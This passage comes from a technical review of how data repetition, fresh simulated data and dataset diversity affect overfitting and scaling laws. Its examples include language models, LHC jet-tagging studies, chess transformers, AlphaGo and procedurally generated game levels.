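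Small batches give noisier gradients, and on a fixed dataset this noise seems to steer training away from solutions that suit only the sample. Vyas and colleagues found no such benefit with fresh data. When they switched a run from small to large batches partway through, its loss quickly dropped to match the curve of a run that had used large batches throughout, though in some cases the curve was shifted in time. A team moving from a fixed dataset to a simulator therefore has no reason to keep batches small, except that large batches use more examples per step. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, may still be worth keeping, since Vyas and colleagues found that it could improve results even on fresh data.

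The most detailed measurements of what repetition costs come from language models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 epochs. They compared each with a model of the same size that had trained on the same total amount of text without repeats. The measure was loss on held-out text, in bits per byte. The excess loss from repetition followed a simple formula:

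excess loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) · N/U

If a model with 100 million parameters trained for four epochs on a text of 500 million tokens (words or parts of words), its loss would be about 0.012 bits per byte higher than if it trained on fresh text instead. With sixteen epochs, the difference would be about 0.066. Doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles both differences.

Chai and Xiong also calculated how many fresh tokens would bring the same improvement as one repeated token. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens, so the disastrous second pass that Vansover-Hager and colleagues constructed did not occur. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for those trained on 300 tokens per parameter.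 Heavy repetition could also raise the loss. Of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same amount of unique text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss.

Larger networks tolerated less repetition when the amount of text stayed fixed. On one billion tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters but after fewer than four for a model with two billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs stayed near four on web text. The number of parameters per unique example matters more than size alone, and a simulator lets a team enlarge the dataset along with the network.

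Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found a similar dependence on N/U in models of up to a billion parameters. They used a formula fitted to single-epoch runs to predict the loss each model would have reached if trained on fresh text, rather than training a second model for every run. Raising weight decay to ten times its standard strength reduced the overfitting coefficient in their formula by about 70%. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their figures may overstate how much repetition harms a well-regularised model.

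Training for 100 epochs did little harm to image classifiers, whereas a dozen epochs can seriously harm a language model. Much of the difference probably comes from how performance was measured. The language models were judged on loss, and the image classifiers also did badly on that measure. Image augmentation probably accounts for some of the rest, because text normally repeats unchanged. Chai and Xiong tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. Between 4 and 16 epochs, loss rose by 0.054 bits per byte with this change, compared with 0.218 without it. In a single epoch, the change made loss slightly worse.

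### Replacing the simulated data during training

Someone with a simulator can also replace the training set periodically. Sainsbury-Dale, Zammit-Mangion and Huser (2022), in *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators*, tested this with networks that take simulated measurements from a random spatial surface and estimate the parameters that produced them. They replaced the simulated data after every epoch, after every 30 epochs, or never, and tried each schedule on a network with about 600,000 parameters and on one with about a tenth as many.

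Regularly replacing the training data brought the training and validation errors closer together. With new data every epoch, the larger network reached a lower validation error than the smaller one. Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues conclude that frequent replacement lets researchers use large networks that would overfit a fixed dataset. The evidence consists of training curves for one fairly simple statistical model, but the experiment varies both network size and data reuse, which few others on simulated data do.

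In Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues' standard set-up, the program refreshed the simulated datasets but not the parameter settings behind them. It drew 10,000 settings once, then simulated ten new datasets per setting at each refresh. Keeping the settings saves time, because some models need a slow matrix calculation for each one, but the network then trains on the same 10,000 correct answers throughout. They note that one can also draw new settings.

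### The order in which simulations arrive

The argument for unbiased gradients depends on each batch being a random draw from the simulator's whole distribution. A slow simulator running alongside training may not provide that, for three reasons identified by Meyer, Ribes and Raffin (2022) in *Simulation-Based Parallel Training*. A simulation of something that changes over time produces its early states before its late ones. Only a few simulations can run at once, so the available data may cover only a few parameter settings. Memory is also too small to keep all the data. If the network trains on whatever has just arrived, it may lose what it learned from earlier data (catastrophic forgetting).

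Meyer and colleagues studied this with the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic. Their network takes a point's position and a parameter ρ that affects the motion, and predicts how the point will move. They compared training on new simulations with training on three fixed datasets. Every run processed the same number of batches, or about 20 million examples in total.

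| Training data | Trajectories | States per trajectory | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fixed set | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Restricted fixed set | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Subsampled fixed set | 10,000 | 20 | 100 |
| New simulations | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

With the restricted and subsampled sets, validation loss ended almost ten times as high as training loss. New simulations alone did not help. When they went straight into training in order of increasing ρ, the batches were badly unbalanced and validation loss stayed above training loss, even though no example had repeated.

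To fix this, Meyer and colleagues chose ρ at random for each simulation and stored the results in a memory buffer. Once the buffer held several simulations' worth of states, the program drew each batch from it at random and deleted the states it had used. Each example was still used only once, but a batch now mixed early and late states from different simulations. With both changes, training and validation losses fell together, and this run did better than those on the restricted and subsampled sets.

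The run on freshly simulated data did about as well as the run on the full fixed set, which used every state 100 times. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding for images that once a fixed set is varied enough, replacing it with fresh data brings little improvement over the same number of steps. Fresh simulation still has the practical advantage of not requiring storage for the full set. The Lorenz data is easy to store, but Meyer and colleagues designed their method for simulations that produce terabytes.

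Order matters for reused data as well. Chai and Xiong trained some models on each portion of text several times in a row before moving to the next, instead of making repeated passes through the whole text. This raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly eliminated the generalization gap, the difference between held-out and training loss, perhaps because the model had forgotten much of the earlier text. Measuring only the gap would therefore make this training order appear to cure overfitting, even though it made predictions on held-out text worse.

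### What changes inside the network

None of these experiments shows what a network stores when its examples repeat. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked at this in a network small enough to plot. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, gave it inputs of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which only about ten at a time were above zero. The network compresses each input x into two numbers, h, and tries to reconstruct the original:

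h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W and b contain the adjustable weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because h has two components, each training example and each feature corresponds to a point in a plane.

With a small training set, the network stored the individual examples. Each example formed one corner of a regular polygon, while the features were scattered. With many thousands of examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. It could partly reconstruct any new input that contained one of those five. For training sets in between, the pattern was messy and test loss had a double-descent peak, although the data contained no label noise.

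Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears alongside the study, found the same three stages at somewhat different dataset sizes. He also found that the dataset size at which the network began to learn features changed with how often each feature occurred, but not with the weight decay. Networks learned features once each had appeared about ten times. If a feature is present in one input in a thousand, that takes about 10,000 examples.

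Jermyn's explanation of when a network memorises a repeated example compares two benefits. Let T be the number of training examples, n the number of features, p the fraction of inputs that contain a given feature, and A a feature's typical size. Learning one feature reduces the total loss by roughly A · T · p, because the feature occurs in T · p examples. Memorising one example that appears R times reduces it by roughly R · A · n · p, because the example contains n · p features. Memorising is therefore worth more when

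R > T/n

up to a constant factor. In his experiments the boundary lay near 0.4 · T/n for larger datasets, while smaller ones required more repeats than the rule predicts. In one run with 30,000 examples, a single example that appeared five times took the place of one of the five features. In fresh-sample training, R stays at 1 while T keeps growing, so storing an individual example becomes an ever poorer use of the network's limited space. Henighan and colleagues themselves expect their account to be too simple for full-sized networks.

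### How many examples would fit

Morris and colleagues obtained their figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter from random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, so a sequence carried 704 bits. They calculated how many bits a trained model saved when used to encode its training sequences, then increased the number of sequences until the total saving stopped growing. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

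At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 10 million parameters can store 36 million bits, enough for the labels of about 11 million examples with ten equally likely classes. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, it would store far fewer labels. The table applies both rates to the numbers of images in the CIFAR-5m experiment, treating the labels as random.

| Network with 10 million parameters | At 3.6 bits | At 0.785 bits |
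|---|---|---|
| Random labels it can store | 10.8 million | 2.4 million |
| Space taken by 50,000 labels | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Space taken by 5 million labels | 46% | 212% |

At the higher rate, the network would have room to memorise even the five million labels of the fresh-data run, but a single pass gives it little chance to do so. In Song and Ye's experiments, fitting random labels took about 12 · e^(11.1 f) epochs, where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels fill. Labels filling 2% of capacity took about 15 epochs, and labels filling half of it took about 3,000.

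Morris and colleagues also tested how well a large model's loss on a piece of text predicts whether the text was in its training set. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 means chance. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million sequences, 0.71 after 77 million and 0.55 after 171 million.

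## Measured scaling curves on simulated datasets

Comparing two runs shows how much reusing data raises the error at one network size and one length of training. To estimate how much error more simulated data would remove, researchers train networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses. The formula usually has one term that shrinks as the data grows, another that shrinks as the network grows, and a constant called the irreducible loss, which is the error that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited network.

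Some of the most detailed measurements on simulated data come from particle physics, where networks classify jets from proton collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Jet tagging means using the particles in a jet to work out what produced it, for example a top quark, a Higgs boson or a light quark. Nobody knows the origin of a real jet for certain, so physicists train taggers on simulated jets, whose origin the simulator records.

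### A formula for the loss on simulated jets

Vigl and colleagues used JetClass, a public dataset with 100 million simulated training jets in ten classes. Each jet has up to 128 particles, and 21 numbers describe each particle, including its momentum, its type and how far from the collision point its path began. They trained transformers of many sizes on different numbers of jets, using every jet only once, and fitted the formula

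L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of jets. With their fitted values it becomes

L = 0.32 + 11.27/N^0.44 + 7.22/D^0.22

L is the logarithmic loss, which is 2.30 for a network that guesses at random among ten classes. The table gives the data term, 7.22/D^0.22, and the total loss for a network so large that the middle term vanishes. The last column, calculated from that total loss, is the geometric mean over jets of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

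| Jets, each used once | Data term | Loss | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.35 | 0.67 | 51% |
| 100 million | 0.13 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 10 billion | 0.05 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.32 | 73% |

The single-pass runs could not overfit by repetition, but after a million fresh jets, more than half of the loss still comes from having too little data. More jets always help, but halving that part of the loss takes about 23 times as many. The 68% confidence interval for the exponent, 0.21 to 0.23, corresponds to a range of 20 to 27 times as many jets.

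The row for 10 billion jets is an extrapolation to a hundred times the size of JetClass. The irreducible loss is also uncertain. Vigl and colleagues took its value from separate runs that repeated the data, because those runs used far more computation. Its interval, 0.29 to 0.34, is as wide as the entire data term at 10 billion jets.

Network size matters much less here. With a million parameters, the middle term is only 0.026, about a fifth of the data term at 100 million jets. Training takes roughly 240 · N · D arithmetic operations, since the average jet has about 40 particles and each particle requires about six operations per parameter. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest when the middle term is half the data term, because the ratio of the two exponents is one half. For 100 million jets, the best network therefore has only about 130,000 parameters. Halving both terms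 from there would take 4.8 times as many parameters and 23 times as many jets, and so about 110 times the computation.

### What the irreducible loss depends on

The name "irreducible" suggests a limit set by physics, but the value changes with the information the network receives. Vigl and colleagues repeated the fit with four versions of the input:

| Input for each jet | Irreducible loss | Data exponent |
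|---|---|---|
| Momentum and direction only, 40 particles | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| All 21 numbers, 10 particles | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| All 21 numbers, 40 particles | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| All 21 numbers, 128 particles | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Richer inputs more than halved the irreducible loss but barely changed the exponent, so extra jets helped at nearly the same rate. By these fits, a network with the full inputs reaches a loss of 0.74 after training on about 150,000 jets, while one with only momentum and direction could not get below that loss with any number of jets.

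*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a later high-energy physics (HEP) study on a dataset of about 11 billion jets, found the same pattern. Adding each kind of detector information to the input lowered the loss at a given amount of computation. The curves stayed nearly parallel, except the one for the inputs with the least information, which was already close to its floor. According to the paper, a fitted floor also depends on the architecture and the training method. The best possible predictor on the same inputs might do better, and one with access to the raw detector signals might do better still.

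### When repeated jets cause overfitting

To find where repeated passes lead to overfitting, Vigl and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on fixed sets of jets and tracked the validation loss, the loss on jets kept out of training. They classed a network as underfitting if this loss levelled off and as overfitting if it eventually rose. The size of the smallest network that overfitted grew in proportion to D^0.47, where D is the number of jets. With 100 times as many jets, a network has to be about nine times larger before it overfits.

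For networks above this threshold, Vigl and colleagues used early stopping, which keeps the version from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. These networks all reached about the same loss, regardless of size. Early stopping thus removed most of the harm from excess capacity, but it could not make up for the lack of data.

Repetition did lower the loss for a given number of jets. The early-stopped runs followed a curve with the same exponent as the single-pass runs, but with B at 5.79 instead of 7.22. By those central values, repeating a dataset until overfitting begins gives about the same loss as using 2.7 times as many jets once each, though the uncertainty in both values of B makes this a rough figure. Reaching a given loss this way also took about ten times as much computation as with fresh jets and the best network size. Fresh jets were therefore the better use of training time,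 although Charton and Kempe found the reverse on some arithmetic tasks.

*How to scale your HEP ML models* shows more clearly when repetition leads to memorisation. A scaling law fitted to single-pass runs predicts the loss a network would reach on any number of fresh jets. When networks trained on repeated jets, validation loss began to rise at about the point where training loss fell below that prediction. Even the best training on fresh jets would not bring the loss that low, so a network can get there only by memorising its training jets.

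The useful number of passes depended on the amount of data per parameter. For a network with 31.5 million parameters, it was 5 for 10 million jets and 17 for a billion. When a network had much more than about half a million parameters per million jets, repeating jets stopped helping after about four passes.

### Double descent in physics data

In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, Vigl and Heinrich (2025) trained a small transformer to estimate a jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam from the tracks of its particles. They varied the transformer's width from 4 to 2,048 units and trained it on only 40,000 simulated jets for up to 4,000 epochs, far beyond the point where early stopping would have ended the run.

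The larger networks memorised all 40,000 jets. Test loss was worst for networks just large enough to memorise them and fell again for wider ones, as in the linear regressions where the loss peaked near 100 examples. It also rose and then fell during the training of a single large network. In both cases, the loss after the peak never dropped below its best value from before the peak, so the extra capacity brought no net benefit on this task.

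The results differed when they sorted simulated collisions into 15 types and kept the best epoch of each run. With 3,000 collisions, the peak disappeared and test loss kept improving as the network grew. With 150,000 collisions and a deeper network, a peak remained, but the largest networks clearly beat the smaller ones before the peak. One network with a billion parameters outperformed the small ones despite the modest amount of data. However, the gain may be minor in practice. Vigl and colleagues cite a much larger study of jets in which the effect was about one percent of the loss.

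The peak matters less with more data. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, it moved to larger networks as the number of distinct jets grew, and it flattened out beyond about 100 million jets. Those networks were trained with early stopping, so the peak can still appear on smaller datasets when early stopping is used.

### Seven billion jets and the cost of simulating them

ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the LHC, ran a far bigger study of flavour tagging. Flavour tagging distinguishes jets produced by bottom quarks (b-jets) from those produced by charm quarks (c-jets) or lighter particles (light jets). ATLAS published the study, *Carpe Datum*, on 30 January 2026, according to the Technical University of Munich, two of whose researchers contributed.

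*Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that ATLAS fitted a scaling law to smaller runs and used it to plan a b-jet tagger with 86 million parameters and 7.7 billion training jets. The tagger then in use had 12 million parameters and had trained on 417 million simulated jets. Physicists judge such taggers by background rejection, the number of unwanted jets for each one wrongly accepted. At settings that accept only the clearest b-jets, the new tagger improved rejection by a factor of up to 1.8 for c-jets and 1.4 for light jets. If the old tagger let through one c-jet in 100, a 1.8-fold improvement would reduce that to one in 180.

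The improvement matched the forecast from the smaller runs. CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws* explains why this was not guaranteed. A detector has limited resolution, so extra jets would have helped little if existing taggers had already extracted nearly everything it records. The physicists saw no sign of saturation at 7.7 billion jets. The network also grew sevenfold, so the full gain cannot be attributed to the extra data.

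In the ATLAS fit, loss falls slowly as compute increases. With the best split of compute between network and data, loss is proportional to C^(−0.07), where C is the total compute, so lowering it by 10% takes about 4.5 times as much compute.

ATLAS included the computing needed for simulation in that budget. Giacalone notes that producing simulated collisions is one of the most computationally intensive tasks of an LHC experiment, and that most of the computing goes into tracking every particle through the detector material. ATLAS also counted the computing needed to run the finished tagger in many analyses, which favours smaller networks.

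The simulation cost has the opposite effect. Suppose training costs k · N operations per jet and simulating the jet costs s, so that the total for D fresh jets is D · (kN + s). Minimising the JetClass formula for a fixed total gives

A/N^α = (β/α) · kN/(kN + s) · B/D^β

If simulation takes no computation (s = 0), the model term should be half the data term, as before. If simulating a jet takes as much computation as training on it, the model term should be only a quarter of the data term. For 100 million jets, the best network then has about 640,000 parameters instead of 130,000, because it is worth using more computation to learn from each jet when jets take more computation to simulate.

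A simulator can also provide more labels per jet. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the main network was trained to predict the type of jet and, among other things, which tracks began at the same point and what kind of particle left each one. These extra tasks raised training time from 73 to 101 microseconds per jet, but for the same number of training operations, the network classified jets better than one trained on jet types alone.

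Faster simulators would further reduce the computing time needed to generate training data. ALICE, another LHC experiment, is testing a neural network that generates the signals of one detector component about a million times faster than the full calculation, according to Giacalone. But this kind of network learns from a finite set of examples, so its errors carry over into the data it generates.

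Physicists do not yet agree on how to divide a larger compute budget between data and network size. According to the ATLAS fit, a hundredfold increase should go almost entirely into data, with 63 times as many jets and a network only 1.6 times larger. *How to scale your HEP ML models* recommends increasing both about tenfold. It attributes the difference to using larger datasets and retuning the learning rate and batch size at every scale. If large networks are poorly tuned, a fit can underestimate the benefit of extra parameters. ATLAS also counted the compute needed to run the finished tagger, which may have contributed to the difference.

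### Scaling without label noise

Jet tagging is a hard case for unlimited data because different kinds of jet can look alike. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues, 2026) studies a task whose labels contain almost no randomness. The networks learn to predict a squared amplitude, which physicists use to calculate how likely a collision is to produce particles with given momenta. A program computes the exact answer for each training example, but this is very slow for some processes, so a fast substitute (a surrogate) is useful.

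For a collision that produces a top quark, its antiparticle and a Higgs boson, the squared error of a network with a million parameters fell in proportion to D^(−1.93). Ten times as much data made the error about 85 times smaller. Halving the error took 43% more examples, compared with 23 times more for the data term in jet tagging. The fitted error floor was too close to zero to measure.

Bahl and colleagues explain part of the difference with a geometric argument. Suppose D examples are spread evenly through a space with d dimensions. The distance between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network fits a straight-line approximation around each example, its error between examples grows with the square of that distance, so its squared error grows with the fourth power. The loss should then fall at least as fast as

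D^(−4/d)

For these collisions, the dimension is d = 3n − 4, where n is the number of outgoing particles. Three outgoing particles give d = 5 and a minimum exponent of 0.8, while five give d = 11 and a minimum of 0.36. The measured exponents fell as the number of particles rose, but they were higher than these minimums because networks can follow curves as well as straight lines. Collisions with only two outgoing particles were the exception, because their amplitudes have sharp peaks, near which a straight-line approximation works badly.

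In the runs that varied the amount of data, each of these networks made 10,000 passes over a fixed set, and Bahl and colleagues kept the version that did best on validation data. Test error still fell steadily as the dataset grew, and networks with a million parameters did slightly better than those with 10,000. A large network could repeat the data thousands of times without the harm that repetition causes in jet tagging, because memorising exact labels is far less damaging than memorising noisy ones.

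Earlier work on the same collisions had reported that networks stopped improving beyond a certain amount of data. Bahl and colleagues traced this plateau to training that stopped after 100 epochs. With more computation, the error on the largest dataset kept falling.

They also tested whether a scaling law can predict the data needed for a target error. For a process with four outgoing particles, they ran two small trainings, which together took under four minutes. The loss was 0.123 with 100 examples and 0.042 with 320. A scaling law fitted to those two points predicted a loss of 0.001 at 17,000 examples, and the measured loss did cross 0.001 at that size. The forecast worked over a 50-fold increase in data, but the function being learned was smooth and the labels were nearly exact. Using the theoretical minimum exponent instead of the measured one would have given 560,000 examples, more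 than 30 times too many.

### Chess positions labelled by an engine

Chess provides a far larger test, with computed labels from a different source. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games played online by people and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and, at 50 milliseconds per move, took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. Only the labels were computed, since the positions came from real games.

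Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict those estimates directly, without looking ahead at possible continuations as Stockfish does. In a first set of runs, they varied both the size of the network and the number of games:

| Games | Labelled moves | Overfitting | Approximate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 million | With 7 million parameters or more | 295 |
| 100,000 | 168 million | None | 30 |
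| 1 million | 1.6 billion | None | 3 |

The last column assumes that every run had the same number of training steps, as the set-up description implies. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 games removed the overfitting, but it also cut the number of passes over the data tenfold, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more positions from that of less repetition. The middle row does show that networks of these sizes can make about 30 passes over a large enough dataset without visible overfitting.

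The main runs used all 10 million games for 2.67 passes, so even these were not strictly fresh-sample training. None of the networks overfitted, including the largest, with 270 million parameters. Memorised positions cannot explain their skill, since only 1.33% of the test puzzles started from a position in the training set. But the networks did not match the engine that had labelled their data:

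| Player | Tournament rating (Elo) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The gap of 412 Elo points implies that the largest network would score about 9% of the available points against Stockfish. It is still a strong player, with a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. That rating is on a different scale from the tournament ratings.

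The networks' training and test losses improved together as they grew, so overfitting does not explain the gap. Doubling the parameters from 136 million to 270 million added only about 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether further growth would close the rest of the gap. Part of the shortfall arises because the network receives only the current position, so it cannot tell when a move would make a position occur for the third time and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for this.

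Architecture matters as well. In smaller runs on a million games, a transformer solved 83.3% of the puzzles and a convolutional network only 17.3%, although Ruoss and colleagues did little to tune the convolutional network. A network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, reached 2418 without search, so search does not account for all 412 points. More accurate labels made little difference, as the share of puzzles solved stayed between 83% and 86% when Stockfish had ten times as long to label each move.

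The sampling method had a much larger effect. Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions from the data. When they drew the remaining positions in proportion to how often each occurs in real games, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They suggest that too much of the training went to common openings.

### Extrapolation beyond the data and the simulator

A curve can fit every measured point without showing where the loss will level off. *How to scale your HEP ML models* demonstrates this on a toy problem with a known answer. The labels are a fixed network's outputs plus random noise with a variance of 0.01, so the lowest achievable squared error is 0.01. Other networks train on fresh examples at every step. Across the middle of the measured range, their loss followed a straight power law with no visible floor. The floor became measurable only when the loss had almost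 reached it. A fit of the kind used for JetClass, applied to all the runs at once, estimated the floor at 0.011, about 10% too high.

A power law can fit the early part of a curve very well and still give the wrong exponent. On the 11-billion-jet dataset, even a network with about 10,000 parameters kept improving steeply until it had trained on a few hundred million jets. Network size began to matter, and the long-term slope appeared, only after that point. A fit to a smaller dataset could therefore have missed the long-term slope. The number of jets needed to reach that slope depends on the task. It was only about 100,000 for a simplified version of JetClass, so this problem does not invalidate the fit by Vigl and colleagues.

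According to CERN's account of the ATLAS study, if the scaling laws continue to hold, performance would still not have levelled off at 100 billion or even a trillion jets, and using that many would require networks with billions of parameters. A trillion jets is 130 times the study's largest training set. The toy problem shows why the lack of bending in the curves so far is weak evidence that they would not bend over such a large extrapolation.

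None of these curves measures the transfer gap, because the test examples come from the same source as the training data. Vigl and colleagues suggest using scaling laws to measure the effect of simulation quality. Their networks, trained on jets from a fast, simplified detector simulation, approached their limit at a smaller scale than the ATLAS networks, which were trained on jets from the full simulation. The two studies used different kinds of jet, so the simulation may not be the only reason. Even with identical tasks, a lower floor would show that one simulator gives the network more information to separate the classes, not that it is closer to real collisions.

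ATLAS calls its scaling figures a first estimate and asks whether the predicted gains will remain after the calibration that a tagger needs before use. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* reports the measured performance of an earlier tagger on collision data, but ATLAS derived the scaling laws from simulated jets alone.

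## Experiments varying the number of independent scenarios and tasks

In the scaling curves for jets, every jet counts as a separate example, which is reasonable because the simulator draws each collision independently. Many other simulators produce groups of related examples. A rendering program may show the same car model in thousands of pictures, and one simulated game of Go yields well over a hundred board positions. The number of examples can then grow indefinitely while the number of different cars or games stays small.

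### Effective sample size

If a program renders a million pictures of 20 car models, with new lighting and a new camera position each time, the pictures contain a million independent samples of lighting but only 20 of car shape. A network trained on them may handle almost any lighting and still fail on a car whose shape is unlike those 20.

The effective sample size of a dataset is, informally, the number of fully independent examples that would be equally informative. For estimating a simple average there is an exact formula. Let k be the number of car models, n the number of pictures (equally many per model), and ρ the share of the variation between pictures that comes from differences between models. Then

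effective sample size = 1 / (ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 20 models and ρ = 0.1, a thousand pictures are equivalent to 169 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to 200. The figure can't exceed k/ρ, which is 200 here, however many pictures are added. One picture of each of 1,000 different models gives 1,000 independent pictures, five times the number that a million pictures of 20 models provide.

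Training a network is more complicated than taking an average, so this formula does not give the effective size of an image dataset, but the ceiling it describes does appear in experiments.

### AlphaGo's value network

AlphaGo's value network predicts the winner of a Go game from a board position. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained this network on complete human games from the KGS Go server. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome, so the network memorised the outcomes of the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set.

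Another part of AlphaGo used 30 million positions from the same server. At roughly 150 moves per game, these would come from only about 200,000 games, each with one independent outcome.

Silver and colleagues then had the program play 30 million games against itself and kept one position from each. The error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so the gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. Training error rose, as expected if the network could no longer memorise results.

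The two experiments differ in their games as well as their sampling. The test error of 0.37 comes from human games and the 0.234 from self-play, which may be easier to predict, so the gap between training and test error within each dataset is better evidence about overfitting than the fall in test error. The method also discards more than 99% of the positions the program generates, which only makes sense when simulating games takes little compute.

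### Generated game levels

Video games with computer-generated levels allow a more systematic test, because researchers can choose how many levels an agent trains on. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. A random seed determines each level, and there are about four billion seeds. The agents trained by reinforcement learning, using trial and error with a reward for reaching the coin.

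Cobbe and colleagues compared a network that had three convolutional layers with a deeper one. They trained every agent for 256 million time steps, however many levels it trained on. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
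| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The agents trained on unlimited levels played about two million levels, each only once. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, those trained on 100 levels played each level about 20,000 times, and those trained on 16,000 played each about 125 times. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 levels, and the simple network still had a small gap between training and test performance at 16,000.

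With unlimited levels, the gap was within the variation between runs, but the simple network still failed on a tenth of the levels, which overfitting cannot explain. The deeper network, with the same supply of levels and number of steps, failed on fewer than 2%.

The deeper network also overfitted less. The two networks tied on test levels after training on 100 levels, and the deeper one did better with every larger training set. With 4,000 training levels it reached 95.9%, which was higher than the simple network reached with an unlimited supply.

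### Why training scores can rise with more levels

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, where the agent has to explore larger levels and collect several coins. Each agent trained for two billion steps.

| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
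| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As the number of training levels grew, the training score first fell, as it usually does in supervised learning when a larger training set becomes harder to memorise. It then rose, and was higher with unlimited levels than with 100. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an "implicit curriculum". Generated levels vary in difficulty, and with enough of them the agent learns skills that carry over to other levels, including those in the training set.

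This probably matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. A labelled picture provides the correct answer even when the network's guess is wrong, but an agent that never reaches a coin receives no reward to learn from. Skills learned on easier levels can let it reach the coins in harder ones.

The table also shows that adding levels can improve the test score even after the gap between training and test scores has closed. The two scores were equal at 25,600 levels, yet training on an unlimited supply of levels raised the test score by another 30%.

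The number of levels needed to close the gap differs between games. In a third game, where the agent finds its way through random mazes while seeing only the area around it, a gap of 12 percentage points remained at 16,000 levels and closed at about 128,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to the 16 Procgen games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Training scores again rose with more levels in many games.

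Cobbe and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme, a fixed sequence of levels that restarted whenever the agent failed. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth, so their millions of training frames came from about 20 levels. When tested on randomly chosen sequences of levels, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general about the games.

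Greater capacity helped in Procgen too. Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of their network, multiplying its parameter count by about 4 and 16. The larger networks did better on new levels even when trained on only 500 levels, so having few levels was not by itself a reason to use a small network.

### More tokens or more databases

In these games, researchers varied the number of levels but kept the amount of training fixed. In *PLUREL*, Kothapalli, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of synthetic databases and the amount of training. Their program generates relational databases, which consist of linked tables such as customers, products and purchases. It draws a random layout of tables, links their rows, and fills the columns using randomly generated cause-and-effect rules. A transformer then learns to predict hidden cells, an approach already used for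 single tables.

Kothapalli and colleagues trained models on every combination of eight different database counts, from 8 to 1,024, and seven amounts of data, from 0.5 to 32 billion tokens (table cells). They measured the loss on 100 new databases generated by the same program.

Increasing only the number of tokens (cells) or only the number of databases lowered the loss up to a point, after which the loss rose. The paper interprets the rise with more tokens from the same databases as overfitting, and the rise with more databases for the same number of tokens as underfitting. With half a billion tokens and 1,024 databases, the network trains on only about 490,000 tokens from each database. Increasing both together gave the lowest losses.

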